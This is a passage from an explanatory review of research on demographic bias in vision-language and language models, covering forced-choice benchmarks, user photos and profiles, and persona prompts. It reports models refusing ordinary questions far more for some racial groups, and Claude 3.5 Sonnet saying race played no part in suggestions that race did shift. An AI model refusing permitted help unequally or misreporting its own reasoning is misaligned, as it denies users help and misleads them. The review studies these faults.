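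The models' hiring choices often didn't follow from these judgements. They gave Black, Moroccan and Nepali people unfavourable traits but frequently chose them for roles, while they described Germans and Greeks as capable but seldom chose them. This may be because safety training makes models more cautious about obvious hiring decisions than about traits, but Raj and colleagues did not test this. An auditor checking whether a model hires fairly therefore has to test its hiring choices directly.

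*VIGNETTE* gives up strict matching to gain breadth. Its generator drew each person separately, so background, lighting and clothes could vary along with the group. Raj and colleagues argue that some identities come with visible markers and settings, such as a Sikh man's turban, and that removing them would make the pictures unrealistic. That is a fair reason if the aim is to learn how models treat people as they usually appear, but a group's low score could then come from the background, such as a kitchen. The researchers found broadly similar patterns with real photos of people cooking and programming, which makes it less likely that the results are a quirk of artificial images, though real photos have uncontrolled backgrounds too.

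Newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also chose some groups far more often than others when tested on 100 paired images of cooking, though the favored groups differed between models. The pictures showed 200 people and the benchmark has more than 150 identities, so most identities can have appeared only once or twice. Chance alone would then produce very uneven rates.

### Do forced choices create the bias they measure?

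Most of these results come from questions that don't let the model decline. A person asked whether a stranger looks "honest" or "fraudulent" might reasonably object to the question, but *StylisticBias* allowed only "(a)" or "(b)" as an answer. Its scores could therefore include judgements the models would never make unprompted.

However, a forced choice can't easily make a model favor one group consistently. A model with no association between a group and a trait would have to guess, and its guesses would even out over many pairs with the order swapped. But the format can make a slight lean look total, as in the salary example, and force an answer where the model would otherwise have given none.

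Studies have tested this, mostly with text, by adding or removing an option that lets the model avoid choosing. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) repeated questions that language models had answered with "Unknown", this time without that option. The researchers suggest that forcing a choice may have revealed stereotyped associations that the models' caution had kept out of their answers, especially in questions that combined race with gender or with socioeconomic status.

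By contrast, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option rarely moved models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. When models didn't abstain, their preferences were similar to those under forced choice. How often a model abstained was also a poor guide to how biased its other answers were. In a smaller check, *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly found that allowing ties changed the average bias score only from 4.68 to 4.71. But the choice there was about which of two explanations was more technical, and the photos showed the user rather than the subject of the question.

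These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose a model declines to answer 90 of 100 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to eight of the other ten. A forced-choice test might put its bias at 80 per cent, which fairly describes how strongly it leans towards the stereotype, but only eight people in 100 would receive a stereotyped answer. Forced-choice tests are suitable for identifying a model's associations, but they overstate how often users will encounter them.

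Wording matters even when the options stay the same. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five small VLMs about 100 personality traits in 5,010 photos of real faces. They phrased each question in five ways, such as "Is the person in the image [trait]?" and "Does the person look [trait]?", and recorded the probability of "Yes" instead of the final answer. The wording significantly changed the results. The models scored between 98 and 100 on a scale where 100 is the most biased, but that score exaggerates the problem. It counts a trait as biased if any of the five wordings shows a statistically significant difference between groups, however small. If the five tests were independent, an unbiased model would still fail on about 23 traits in 100 by chance:

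1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The photos were also unmatched. The near-perfect scores show that differences between groups are widespread in these models, but don't show how large they are.

### Answers in the model's own words

*Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025) avoids the problem of forced choices by asking open questions. It uses 1,343 image-question pairs built from news photos. GPT-4o scored the answers of 15 VLMs for accuracy, bias and faithfulness to what the image shows. All 15 models received average bias scores from 9.5 to 19.6 out of 100, so VLMs can produce stereotyped content without being forced to choose.

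Across the 15 models, those more faithful to the picture tended to be somewhat more biased (the published scores have a correlation of about 0.5). Phi-4 had the highest faithfulness score, 81.7, but the second-worst bias score, 17.1. Qwen2.5-VL had the least bias, at 9.5, with a faithfulness score of 69.0.

This is possible because an answer can describe a picture correctly and then add a guess. For example, "A woman in a white coat is talking to a patient" may be faithful to the image, and adding "She is probably a nurse" introduces a stereotype without contradicting anything in it. Narayanan and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL tended to avoid mentioning demographics, which lowered its bias score but made its answers less informative. Longer, more detailed answers also contain more that could be marked as biased. One AI judge produced all the scores, so its way of assessing bias may have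 shaped the pattern, although people checked some of its verdicts.

Vision-language models can still stereotype people when asked open questions. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six older VLMs ten questions about people, using ten generated pictures for each of five racial and ethnic groups. They flagged a response when a model kept giving much the same answer and the other models answered differently. LLaVA-NeXT was flagged on 17 per cent of the questions that invited an inference, such as "What kind of personality might this person have?", and on under 3 per cent of those about visible things. In one case, it linked a Black person's facial symmetry and skin tone to personal qualities, while InternVL2 warned that a picture can't reveal personality. Because the method compares models with each other, it would miss a stereotype that all six shared.

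### Unequal refusals

A model can also treat groups differently by declining to answer. Four of the six models in *VISTA* refused at most 2.2 per cent of questions about people in any group. The other two refused often, and more for some groups than others. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 per cent of questions about Asian people and 49.1 per cent of those about Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 per cent for Asian people and 35.4 per cent for Black people. Liao and colleagues counted empty replies and general warnings about judging by appearance as refusals too.

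The pictures were not matched between groups, and with only ten per group, a few unusual ones could affect the rates. The gap persisted with real photos, but there were again only ten per group. Asking the same questions about matched pictures, such as those in FOCUS, would show whether the face itself triggers the refusals.

Whether a refusal does harm depends on the question. A model is right to decline to guess a stranger's personality, but it should not decline only for some groups. Refusing to describe a photo withholds ordinary help, for example from a blind user who wants to know who is in it. *VISTA* found gaps between groups with both kinds of question.

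Refusals can also distort the other benchmarks, because researchers usually leave them out of the scores. *StylisticBias* excludes them, and REFLECT discarded 35 per cent of its comparisons about approachability, mostly because models refused to choose. The share that remained differed by about 11 percentage points between racial groups, so the approachability results don't represent every group equally.

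## How a user's photo or profile changes unrelated answers

A photo can also show the person who is asking. Someone might attach a selfie, or use an app that stores a profile picture, and then ask a VLM to explain eigenvalues. The user's looks are irrelevant to the request but can still affect the answer. The model can infer an attribute such as gender from the photo, associate it with certain tastes or abilities, and write a simpler explanation for a woman than it would for a man. The user has nothing to compare the explanation with, so this is harder to notice than an offensive remark about a portrait.

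A written profile can have a similar effect. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a stored user profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of 15 language models on a test of emotional understanding.

### A selfie attached to an ordinary request

In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota and colleagues used user photos to get around refusals. When they put questions from four existing bias benchmarks to newer models, GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 49 to 97 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 81 to 100 per cent. In their own test, they told each model that the user had attached a photo of themselves, then asked for something that wasn't about the person in it, and no model refused.

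The photos came from FairFace, a collection of face pictures labelled with two genders and seven racial groups. The researchers gave 20 models three tasks:

- Write a short story about an imaginary person, stating the character's job, education, family situation and personality, among other things. Each model wrote one story for each of 500 photos per group, and a separate language model extracted the details.
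- Explain a term such as "entropy" or "fugue" so that the user can understand it. There were 120 terms from six subjects, and a separate language model picked the explanation with the most technical vocabulary. It agreed with human judges on 97 of 100 pairs.
- Answer college-level multiple-choice questions in six scientific and medical subjects.

The researchers require an unbiased model's outputs to be statistically independent of the user's demographics. For example, nurses should appear as often in stories written for women as in those written for men. A model can meet this requirement by ignoring the photo. It may also give the character the user's gender, as long as the character's job, education and other traits don't vary with the user. The researchers left out age because it is reasonable to explain things more simply to a child.

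### Total variation distance

To measure departures from independence, Hirota and colleagues take one detail, such as the job "nurse", and calculate what share of the nurse stories went to each group of users. With *k* groups of equal size, each should receive a share of 1/*k*. The total variation distance adds up the differences between the actual shares *p* and this ideal, and halves the sum:

TVD = ½ × (|*p*₁ − 1/*k*| + |*p*₂ − 1/*k*| + … + |*pₖ* − 1/*k*|)

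The largest possible value is 1 − 1/*k*, which occurs when one group receives all the nurse stories. Dividing by this maximum and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100.

Suppose a model writes 40 stories about nurses, 30 for women and 10 for men. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the distance is:

½ × (|0.75 − 0.5| + |0.25 − 0.5|) = 0.25

The maximum for two groups is 0.5, so the score is 50. With two groups, the score is always the gap between their percentage shares, which here is 75 minus 25.

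For stories, the researchers score each attribute, such as a job or personality trait, then average the scores. For explanations, they use the share of comparisons in which each group received the more technical version. For exams, they compare the groups' accuracy.

Even an unbiased model would score above zero on the stories. A job that appears in only one story always scores 100, because that story went to a user in just one of the groups. The formula doesn't correct for this, so a model that uses many unusual jobs can look more biased than one that repeats a few common ones. This makes the scores better for spotting large differences between models than for measuring how much bias a single model has.

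### What the photo changed

The table shows the scores of five of the 20 models, including the lowest and highest gender scores for stories.

| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Exams, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.33 | 19.50 | 4.91 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 14.53 | 16.80 | 3.59 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 26.29 | 21.19 | 6.88 | 1.47 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.57 | 24.52 | 14.41 | 1.63 |
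| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.03 | 26.49 | 2.85 | 1.36 |

If every detail were equally skewed, GPT-5's score of 14.53 would mean a split of about 57 to 43 between men and women, and InternVL3.5-14B's score would mean 74 to 26. Jobs were more skewed than most other details. For jobs alone, InternVL3.5-14B scored 71.67, equivalent to a split of 86 to 14. Mechanics appeared more often in stories for men and nurses in stories for women. Health workers appeared more often in stories for Black users and lawyers in stories for white users.

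The photo had much less effect on explanations. Sixteen of the 20 models had gender scores below 5, so men and women received the more technical version almost equally often. InternVL3-14B's score of 14.41 corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43. In science and computing, men tended to get the more technical version. This may not be an advantage, since the user had asked for an explanation they could understand.

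Exam accuracy barely differed between users. For a model that gets about 90 per cent of the questions right, GPT-5's gender score of 0.50 would mean a gap of less than one percentage point. Stories leave a model more room for stereotypes than exam questions, which have one correct answer. A good result on one task was a poor predictor of results on the others. InternVL3.5-14B had the worst gender score for stories but one of the better ones for explanations.

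However, the story scores may not show what a model assumes about the user. Suppose a model gives the character the user's gender in 90 per cent of stories, which the researchers allow, and makes one in five female characters a nurse but no male ones. Nurses would then appear in 18 of every 100 stories for female users and 2 of every 100 for male users, and "nurse" would score 80. But the model would have chosen the job based on the character's gender, so the score would reflect a stereotype about women in fiction rather than an assumption about the user. Comparing only stories with female characters across male and female users would separate the two explanations.

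Hirota and colleagues also tried to correct this by adding a sentence that asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to bear in mind that people should not be judged by race, gender, age or other physical characteristics. Its gender score for stories fell only from 27.32 to 25.22. They tried this on one model and one task, so the result may not hold for other models, tasks or reminders.

### Identity inferred from hints

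Even without a photo, a language model can infer who a user is from hints in the conversation and adapt its answers. Researchers call this implicit personalization.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used 14,000 simulated conversations to study how a user's profile changes unrelated answers. A scripted user asked three small text-only models for advice about food, drinks or hobbies, or for jokes about their character. Some users stated their age, gender, race or social class at the start, while others said nothing about themselves. The topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup.

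When users who hadn't stated their identity asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers. But the models' internal numbers did change with the topic of conversation. The researchers measured this with probes, simple classifiers like the one that distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals. After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. Gemma's probe was erratic even after neutral conversations, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact figures.

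To see whether this affected the answers, the researchers also asked for things that depend on identity, such as a story about the user at a festival from their own culture. After stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about K-pop and Korean street food. This shows that the stereotype affected the answer, but the request encouraged guessing, so it is weaker evidence about requests where identity is irrelevant.

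Some users stated one identity and then discussed topics associated with another, such as a man who talked about designing clothes. The models should have relied on the statement, which is much better evidence than the topic. But a probe that predicted the user's gender from Llama's internal activations was wrong up to 38.6 per cent of the time. Gemma's answers also mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often. Steering the models' activations towards the stated identity largely prevented such errors.

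In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) used real purchases instead of scripted hints. They gave five language models the Amazon purchase histories of 3,449 Americans, who had bought 272 items on average, and asked whether each buyer was male or female. The models did moderately well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 0.67 and 0.70, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes lowered these scores by only about 0.01, though they then declined to answer in 2 to 7 per cent of cases.

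The models' explanations relied on products such as cosmetics for women and tools for men. Some of these links were wrong for the buyers in the data. All five models associated vehicle lift kits and DVD players with men, for example, but women were more likely to have bought them. More generally, the products that the models linked with men overlapped more with actual buying patterns than those they linked with women. This general result is stronger evidence than the individual examples, because such unusual products may have had few buyers.

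Even a fairly accurate guess about gender can be a poor route to a recommendation. Suppose 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men would like a certain product. A model guesses a buyer's gender correctly 70 per cent of the time and recommends the product only to those it takes for women. If its mistakes have nothing to do with who likes the product, it will be right about a buyer's taste 54 per cent of the time:

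0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

That is barely better than chance. The purchase history is direct evidence of what the buyer likes, and reducing it to "male" or "female" discards most of it.

### Stereotyped recommendations

In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for each of 15 groups, such as Asian women or Black men, giving it no information beyond gender and race. They repeated each request 15 times. Words such as "hair", "oil" and "beard" were more typical of the lists for Black people, and "facial", "tea" and "rice" of those for Asian people. The lists for white people featured headphones, smartwatches and reusable bottles. After the researchers removed direct mentions of race and gender, a classifier could still distinguish the recommendations for white people from those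 for other racial groups with an average accuracy of 98 per cent.

However, the prompt asked the model to explain why people in that group would need each product. A model that followed the instructions had to produce differences, and some may reflect real demand, such as for products suited to particular types of hair. The researchers didn't compare the lists with what people buy. The results for men and women are also hard to use, because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which words belong to which gender. The study shows which associations GPT-4o produces on request, but not whether they would appear in answers to a user who merely mentioned being Asian.

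For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood suggestions to seven chatbots. In some, the user stated their race and asked the chatbot to keep it in mind. In others, the user only hinted at it, by writing in a dialect or mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The rest gave no indication of the user's race. The researchers then used official statistics to check how many people of the user's race studied or lived in the suggested places.

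When users stated their race, the suggestions shifted strongly towards places with more people of that race, except for white users. Mentioning something associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. The accompanying descriptions also changed. All users had the same transport needs, but those writing in a Black dialect were told more about buses and the subway, and those writing in an Asian-associated dialect were told more about access by car.

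The researchers also asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the suggestions, but a user can't rely on a chatbot's denial. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet told Black users that race had influenced it, the suggested neighbourhoods were 36.5 per cent Black on average. When it said that race had played no part, the average was still 17.1 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for users who gave no hint of their race.

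### Pictures and words compared

A model has to infer a user's gender or race from a photo, whereas text can state it. To see whether this matters, Hirota and colleagues gave the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B statements like "Hi! I'm a woman" and asked it for stories. Its gender score was 21.43, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related vision-language model, scored 27.32 when given photos. The researchers suggest that photos may trigger stereotypes more effectively because the cue is less explicit, or that training on images may add to the bias.

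The comparison can't show that photos have a stronger effect, because it changes the model along with the cue. A better test would give the same VLM both versions of the cue. Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar (2025) did this in *A Thousand Words or An Image* for role-play, where the model takes on a persona instead of serving a user. They created 40 personas, such as a 35-year-old male chef from Paris, each as a detailed description and as a generated picture. Five models then answered 60 questions in character.

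Descriptions usually worked better than pictures. When an AI judge compared two answers by the same model, it chose the one based on the description at least 97.9 per cent of the time for each of the four models. Human raters also favoured descriptions, but by less, giving GPT-4o's answers 3.25 for descriptions and 2.71 for pictures. The description-based answers also had richer vocabulary, which may have made the judge favour them.

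The models could also use words inside a picture. When Broomfield and colleagues printed a short description of the persona under the image, GPT-4o's score for staying in character rose from 3.03 to 3.91, above its 3.44 with the detailed text. A picture alone may therefore not convey facts such as a person's home city. But the researchers left gender out of their questions, so the study doesn't show whether a face conveys gender less effectively than a sentence.

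*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of names, conversation histories and direct statements of identity on seven text-only models. Highly explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than subtle ones. The study didn't include photos, which may work differently because they can make gender obvious without naming it.

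The choice of cue can reverse which group appears to do better. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice whose correct answers didn't depend on race or gender. They signalled the user's race through names, dialect, past conversations or direct statements. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues clearly gave opposite results for which race did better. An audit using a single cue would have differed from the majority of cues on which group did better in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

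A cue to a user's identity can change a model's answers for reasons other than identity. Dialect, for example, also changes the grammar and vocabulary of a request. Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo 2 never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. Hirota and colleagues balanced age and race between the photos of men and women but did not use matched pairs, so make-up, glasses or expression could still differ. A difference in exam answers would be a fault whatever caused it, but it would not prove that the model had reacted to gender itself.

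### Personalization or bias?

One objection to requiring that answers be independent of the user's demographics is that people often want answers that suit them. Ignoring information that a user has provided can be as unhelpful as guessing. A user may attach a photo so that the model will take it into account. Some may hope for a story about someone like themselves, and a Black student who mentions race when asking about universities may want to hear about historically Black colleges.

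Hirota and colleagues reply that neither the request nor the face in their tasks reveals what the user knows or likes, so a model that adapts its explanation to a woman's photo must be inferring her knowledge from her gender. They define this as stereotyping. They draw on counterfactual fairness, the principle that a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group and everything else been equal.

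The reply is most convincing for the exams, because the correct option is the same for everyone. It also works well for the explanations, since a face is a poor guide to someone's knowledge of physics and a user can ask for more or less detail. It is less convincing for the stories, because people rarely mention a photo for no reason. A model might reasonably treat the photo as a hint about the kind of character the user would enjoy, even though the prompt suggests it is irrelevant by asking for a story about an imaginary person. The requirement is easier to defend when an app attaches a profile picture automatically, since the user didn't choose to mention it.

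A perfect score also doesn't guarantee a fair answer. A model that wrote every story about a male engineer would get a perfect score of zero, because all users would receive the same stories. Kantharuban and colleagues found that suggestions for users who gave no hint of their race closely resembled those for white users, so other users had to reveal more about themselves to get suggestions that suited them equally well. Removing all signs of identity would give everyone the same answers but leave this default toward white users in place.

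The researchers conclude that when a user's wishes are unclear, a chatbot can either use race and risk stereotyping, or ignore it and serve some users less well. They think it should adapt only when the user wants it to, and should tell the user when it does. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) applies a similar rule to speech models, treating adaptation as appropriate only when the user explicitly requests it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes removing only the identity details that a request doesn't need.

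But a model can adapt badly even when users ask it to adapt. When Black users stated their race and asked Llama 3.1 70B to consider it in suggesting neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago, the model reduced a large and varied population to a few places, which were home to only 7.8 per cent of those cities' Black residents.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness tests too often reward ignoring differences. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. Yet US law may require a shop that bans headwear to accommodate a job applicant's hijab, even though the shop may refuse a baseball cap. The team built 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same, so a model can't do well on both halves by always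 doing one or the other. Hirota and colleagues' tasks resemble only the second half, so a model that ignored its users completely would pass.

A model may be aware of a relevant difference even when its answer ignores it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler than working out which differences matter. Making models identify the relevant differences before deciding improved their results on four benchmarks.

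Requiring a model to give the same answer regardless of the user's photo or profile is reasonable when the user's tastes are irrelevant to the request, but that standard needs changing for preference questions. It would forbid using even an accurate base rate for the user's age group, which is a sound guide until the user supplies better evidence, such as pictures of prints they already own. A fair test of preference questions therefore has to vary the evidence about the user's taste as well as the face.

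## Predicting how a demographic group would react to an image

Some questions are about a group. For example, a museum might ask a VLM how visitors over 60 would react to a poster. The model isn't expected to predict each visitor's reaction, so a base rate for the group is the right kind of answer, but it still has to be accurate.

People often ask such questions with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as, or on behalf of, a described person or group. These prompts appeal to designers and researchers because surveys and user studies are slow and expensive.

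### Why a changed answer proves little

Suppose a VLM rates the pleasantness of a beach photo at 5.8 out of 7, but at 5.2 when told to answer as someone over 60. The drop shows that the instruction affected the rating, but not that older people like the photo less. If their actual average rating is 6.0, mentioning age increased the model's error from 0.2 to 0.8.

A persona can change a model's answers in a way that looks convincing but is wrong. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compared models given personas with 56 people with low vision whose reading ability had been measured. Each persona stated one reader's letter-chart result, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. The models then had to copy sentences labelled with smaller and smaller print sizes. Three leading models copied every sentence when they had no persona, but stopped early when given one, as a person with poor sight would.

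But the models mostly repeated the letter-chart result. Gemini 3.8 Flash's predictions were within one chart line of it for 50 of the 56 readers, although people often read sentences better or worse than single letters. No persona predicted a reader's limit better than copying the letter-chart result from the prompt would have. The prompt contained enough information to do better, because a simple regression on the same three facts could partly predict who read worse than expected from the letter chart.

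Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, therefore measure three things separately:

- Competence is how closely a model's ratings match people's average ratings when the prompt mentions no group.
- Responsiveness is how much a model's answer changes when a user attribute is different, here the stated age.
- Fidelity is how well that change matches the difference between real people on the same images.

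A model can do well on the first two and fail the third. People of all ages prefer a picture of a puppy to one of a car crash, and ratings differ much more between such images than between age groups. A model can therefore match the average ratings closely while getting every age difference backwards.

### Seventeen models and 822 people

Ridoy and colleagues used OASIS, a public set of 900 photos of people, scenes, objects and animals. It labels 167 of them as sensitive because they contain nudity, violence or injury. The ratings came from 822 people aged 18 to 74, and each person rated one of four lists of 225 images. About half the people rated valence, which is how pleasant an image is, and the others rated arousal, which is how calm or stirred up it makes them feel. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

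The researchers asked 17 VLMs from seven developers to rate the same images under four prompts. One prompt mentioned no age, and the others told the model to imagine being 18 to 29, 30 to 59, or 60 or older. The models could use one decimal place in their ratings, because whole numbers would have been too coarse to show differences between age groups as small as those in people's ratings. The models also described the emotion each image evoked and chose one of eight labels for it, such as "joy" or "fear".

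### Estimating the human age effect for each image

The obvious method is to subtract young people's average rating of an image from older people's. But only five to nine people aged 60 or over rated the pleasantness of any one image. If individual ratings typically vary by 1.2 points, an average of six ratings is uncertain by about half a point:

1.2 / √6 ≈ 0.49

That is as large as many of the differences the researchers wanted to measure, so they used raters of every age. Broadly, they looked at how steeply an image's ratings rose or fell with raters' age.

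They first converted each person's age to a standard scale, *z*. The people who rated pleasantness were 37.2 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 12.2 years, so someone aged 49 has a *z* of about 1. They then split each rating into parts:

rating = α + *u* + *v* + (β + *s*) × *z* + ε

Here α is the average for the list, *u* is the person's habit of giving high or low ratings, and *v* is how pleasant people find this image compared with the rest of the list. β is the trend with age that all images on the list share, *s* is how far this image departs from that trend, and ε is the remaining noise.

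The human age effect, *s*, is the change in a photo's ratings per standard deviation of age, minus the change for the list as a whole. If ratings rise by 0.03 points across the list and by 0.13 for one photo, that photo's *s* is 0.10, which is about a third of a point between a 23-year-old and a 67-year-old.

Separating *s* from β matters because different people rated each list. If the older raters of one list happened to be cheerful, all its images would seem to appeal to older people. β accounts for this. The method also pulls uncertain estimates towards the typical value, so a few odd ratings can't produce a huge age effect.

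The researchers found detectable age effects on pleasantness for 691 of the 900 images, but on arousal for only 59. They therefore based their main conclusions on pleasantness.

They calculated the models' age effects similarly, by fitting a line through the ratings from the three personas and subtracting the average for the list. A model's fidelity would therefore not change if it simply rated everything lower when given an older persona.

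### Why pleasantness has to be removed

An image's average pleasantness correlates with its human age effect at 0.897, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Older raters tended to rate pleasant images higher and unpleasant images lower than young raters did, as the human column of the table below shows. The estimation method may strengthen the correlation somewhat, because it allows *v* and *s* to be related and can use pleasantness to estimate the age effect where there is little evidence about age.

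A model could use this pattern without any information about how particular images affect older people. If it made all its ratings more extreme when told to answer as an older person, its age effects would correlate strongly with the human ones.

The researchers therefore measured fidelity with a partial correlation, which compares only the variation that pleasantness doesn't explain. They fitted a curve that predicts the human age effect from pleasantness and its square, then subtracted each image's predicted effect from its actual effect. They did the same for the model's age effects and correlated the two sets of differences.

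Suppose two photos are equally pleasant, and older people usually rate photos like these 0.2 points higher than young people do. Older people rate the first photo 0.5 points higher than young people do and the second 0.1 points lower. Subtracting the usual 0.2-point difference leaves +0.3 and −0.3. A faithful model would also favour the first photo over the second when it answers as an older person. A model that only exaggerated its ratings would treat both alike.

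Even a perfect model could not reach 1 on this measure, because the human effects are estimates. The researchers calculated that about 35 per cent of the variation left after removing pleasantness is real rather than noise. The highest attainable correlation is the square root of that share:

√0.354 ≈ 0.595

A second method, which split the raters into two halves and compared them, gave a similar ceiling of 0.62.

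### Good average ratings, poor age differences

The table shows the results for six of the 17 models, including the highest and lowest value in each column.

| Model | Competence | Average change, older minus young persona | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.923 | −0.116 | 0.058 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.919 | −0.045 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.902 | −0.226 | 0.072 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.895 | −0.143 | 0.093 |
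| GPT-5.2 | 0.891 | −0.091 | −0.030 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.837 | +0.010 | 0.044 |

When the prompt didn't give an age, the models' ratings correlated strongly with people's average ratings (median 0.891). But the models rated pleasant images higher than people did and unpleasant images lower.

Sixteen of the 17 models rated the images lower when answering as an older person than when answering as a young one, and the drop was statistically clear for 13. Older human raters scored the images 0.111 points higher on average than young ones, but there were so few older raters that the true difference could be zero.

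Fidelity ranged from −0.030 to 0.093. The best model reached about 16 per cent of the ceiling and the median model about 6 per cent. Only two models had scores clearly above zero, and neither score was still clearly above zero after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Models that reacted more strongly to age were no more accurate about it.

The models agreed with each other much more than with people. Their age effects had an average correlation of 0.428 between pairs of models, and models from different developers agreed as much as those from the same developer. Their answers seem to reflect a shared idea of what older people like, but the study can't show where that idea comes from.

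The models also treated old age more as a category than as a gradual change. In a typical model, when the young and older personas rated an image differently, the middle persona's rating matched one of theirs 72 per cent of the time and fell between them only 19 per cent of the time. When no age was stated, ratings were closest to the middle persona's in 13 models and to the young persona's in the other four.

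In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), models also predicted individual raters' responses to images, with and without being told the rater's age, gender, country and emotional state. Ridoy and colleagues describe the changes from adding these details as small and inconsistent. Their own age prompts had larger and more uniform effects, but on the wrong images.

### Pleasant images that the models marked down

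Averages don't show which kinds of images the models got wrong, so the next table divides the images by whether OASIS labels them as sensitive and whether people found them pleasant on average. Each figure is the older group's rating minus the young group's, and the last column averages all 17 models.

| Images | Number | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, pleasant | 54 | +0.443 | −0.845 |
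| Sensitive, unpleasant | 113 | −0.231 | −0.171 |
| Other, pleasant | 539 | +0.227 | −0.033 |
| Other, unpleasant | 194 | −0.107 | −0.039 |

The 54 pleasant but sensitive images mostly show nudity or erotic scenes. All 17 models rated them lower when answering as an older person, by 0.298 to 1.491 points, but older people rated them higher than young people did. These images make up 6 per cent of the set but account for about half of the models' average drop. On the violent and distressing images, the models' ratings shifted in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount.

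The human figure for the 54 images is uncertain (95 per cent interval +0.10 to +0.86), but every model fell below that range. Older people who take part in online studies may be less easily offended than others their age, so the gap might be smaller in the wider population.

Stating the age also made predictions less accurate. Ridoy and colleagues used the models to predict the average ratings of people aged 60 or over, after adjusting for the models' tendency to exaggerate. The typical error rose from 0.756 points without an age in the prompt to 0.789 with the older persona. Seven models became clearly worse and none clearly better. On the 54 images, the error rose from 0.754 to 1.214. The young raters' averages predicted older people's ratings better, with an error of 0.583. Adding a model's age adjustment to those averages made them less accurate for all 17 models.

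Stating a young age could help or harm. On OASIS, the young persona moved one of six models clearly closer to raters aged 18 to 29 but moved three further away. The researchers also used 450 images from NAPS, another photo set, whose raters were 24 on average. There, the young persona improved none of the six models and made one worse.

### Memories, grandchildren and retirement

The models' descriptions suggest what they associate with age. Words about memory, such as "nostalgic" and "reminds", appeared in 3.7 per cent of the young persona's descriptions and 31.8 per cent of the older persona's. Words about vulnerability, such as "frail" and "worry", rose from 11.0 to 21.4 per cent, and words about excitement fell from 15.7 to 6.4 per cent. The older persona mentioned grandchildren in 194 descriptions, and the young persona never did. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro rated one photo of a cliff diver 6.0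 as the young persona. As the older persona, it rated the photo 3.0 and wrote about risk and safety, although older people rated that photo slightly higher than young people did.

Models whose descriptions were more nostalgic tended to lower their ratings more on average. But within a typical model, images tended to get higher ratings when their descriptions gained words about memory, and lower ratings when they gained words about vulnerability. The models rated each image before describing it, so these words can't have caused the ratings.

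The drop on nude images could also come from safety training, if an older persona makes a model more careful about sexual content. To test this, Ridoy and colleagues replaced the age with "a retired person" or "a cautious person" for six models and 300 images. The retired persona changed the ratings of much the same images as the older persona, with a median correlation of 0.75, and most models' answers contained at least as much reminiscing. The cautious persona lowered ratings generally, and its changes had a correlation of only 0.46 with those of the older persona. The answers it produced discussed danger rather than memories.

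General caution therefore can't explain the whole pattern, although it may explain part of the drop on sensitive images. The retired persona is a weak control because "retired" already implies an older person, and the prompt still told the model to answer as someone "in this age group". The result shows that a model can apply stereotypes about old age without being given a specific age, but it doesn't show whether age or retirement affected the answers.

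### Other ways of asking

The wording of a persona prompt can change how strongly a model reacts. Ridoy and colleagues tested five models with seven other formats, including exact ages, two paraphrases and a request to reason first. Six gave similar results. The seventh presented the age as an answer in a short interview, which nearly removed the drop on pleasant sensitive images, shrinking it from 0.812 to 0.065 points in the median model. But fidelity remained close to zero, so the models' weaker reactions were no more accurate.

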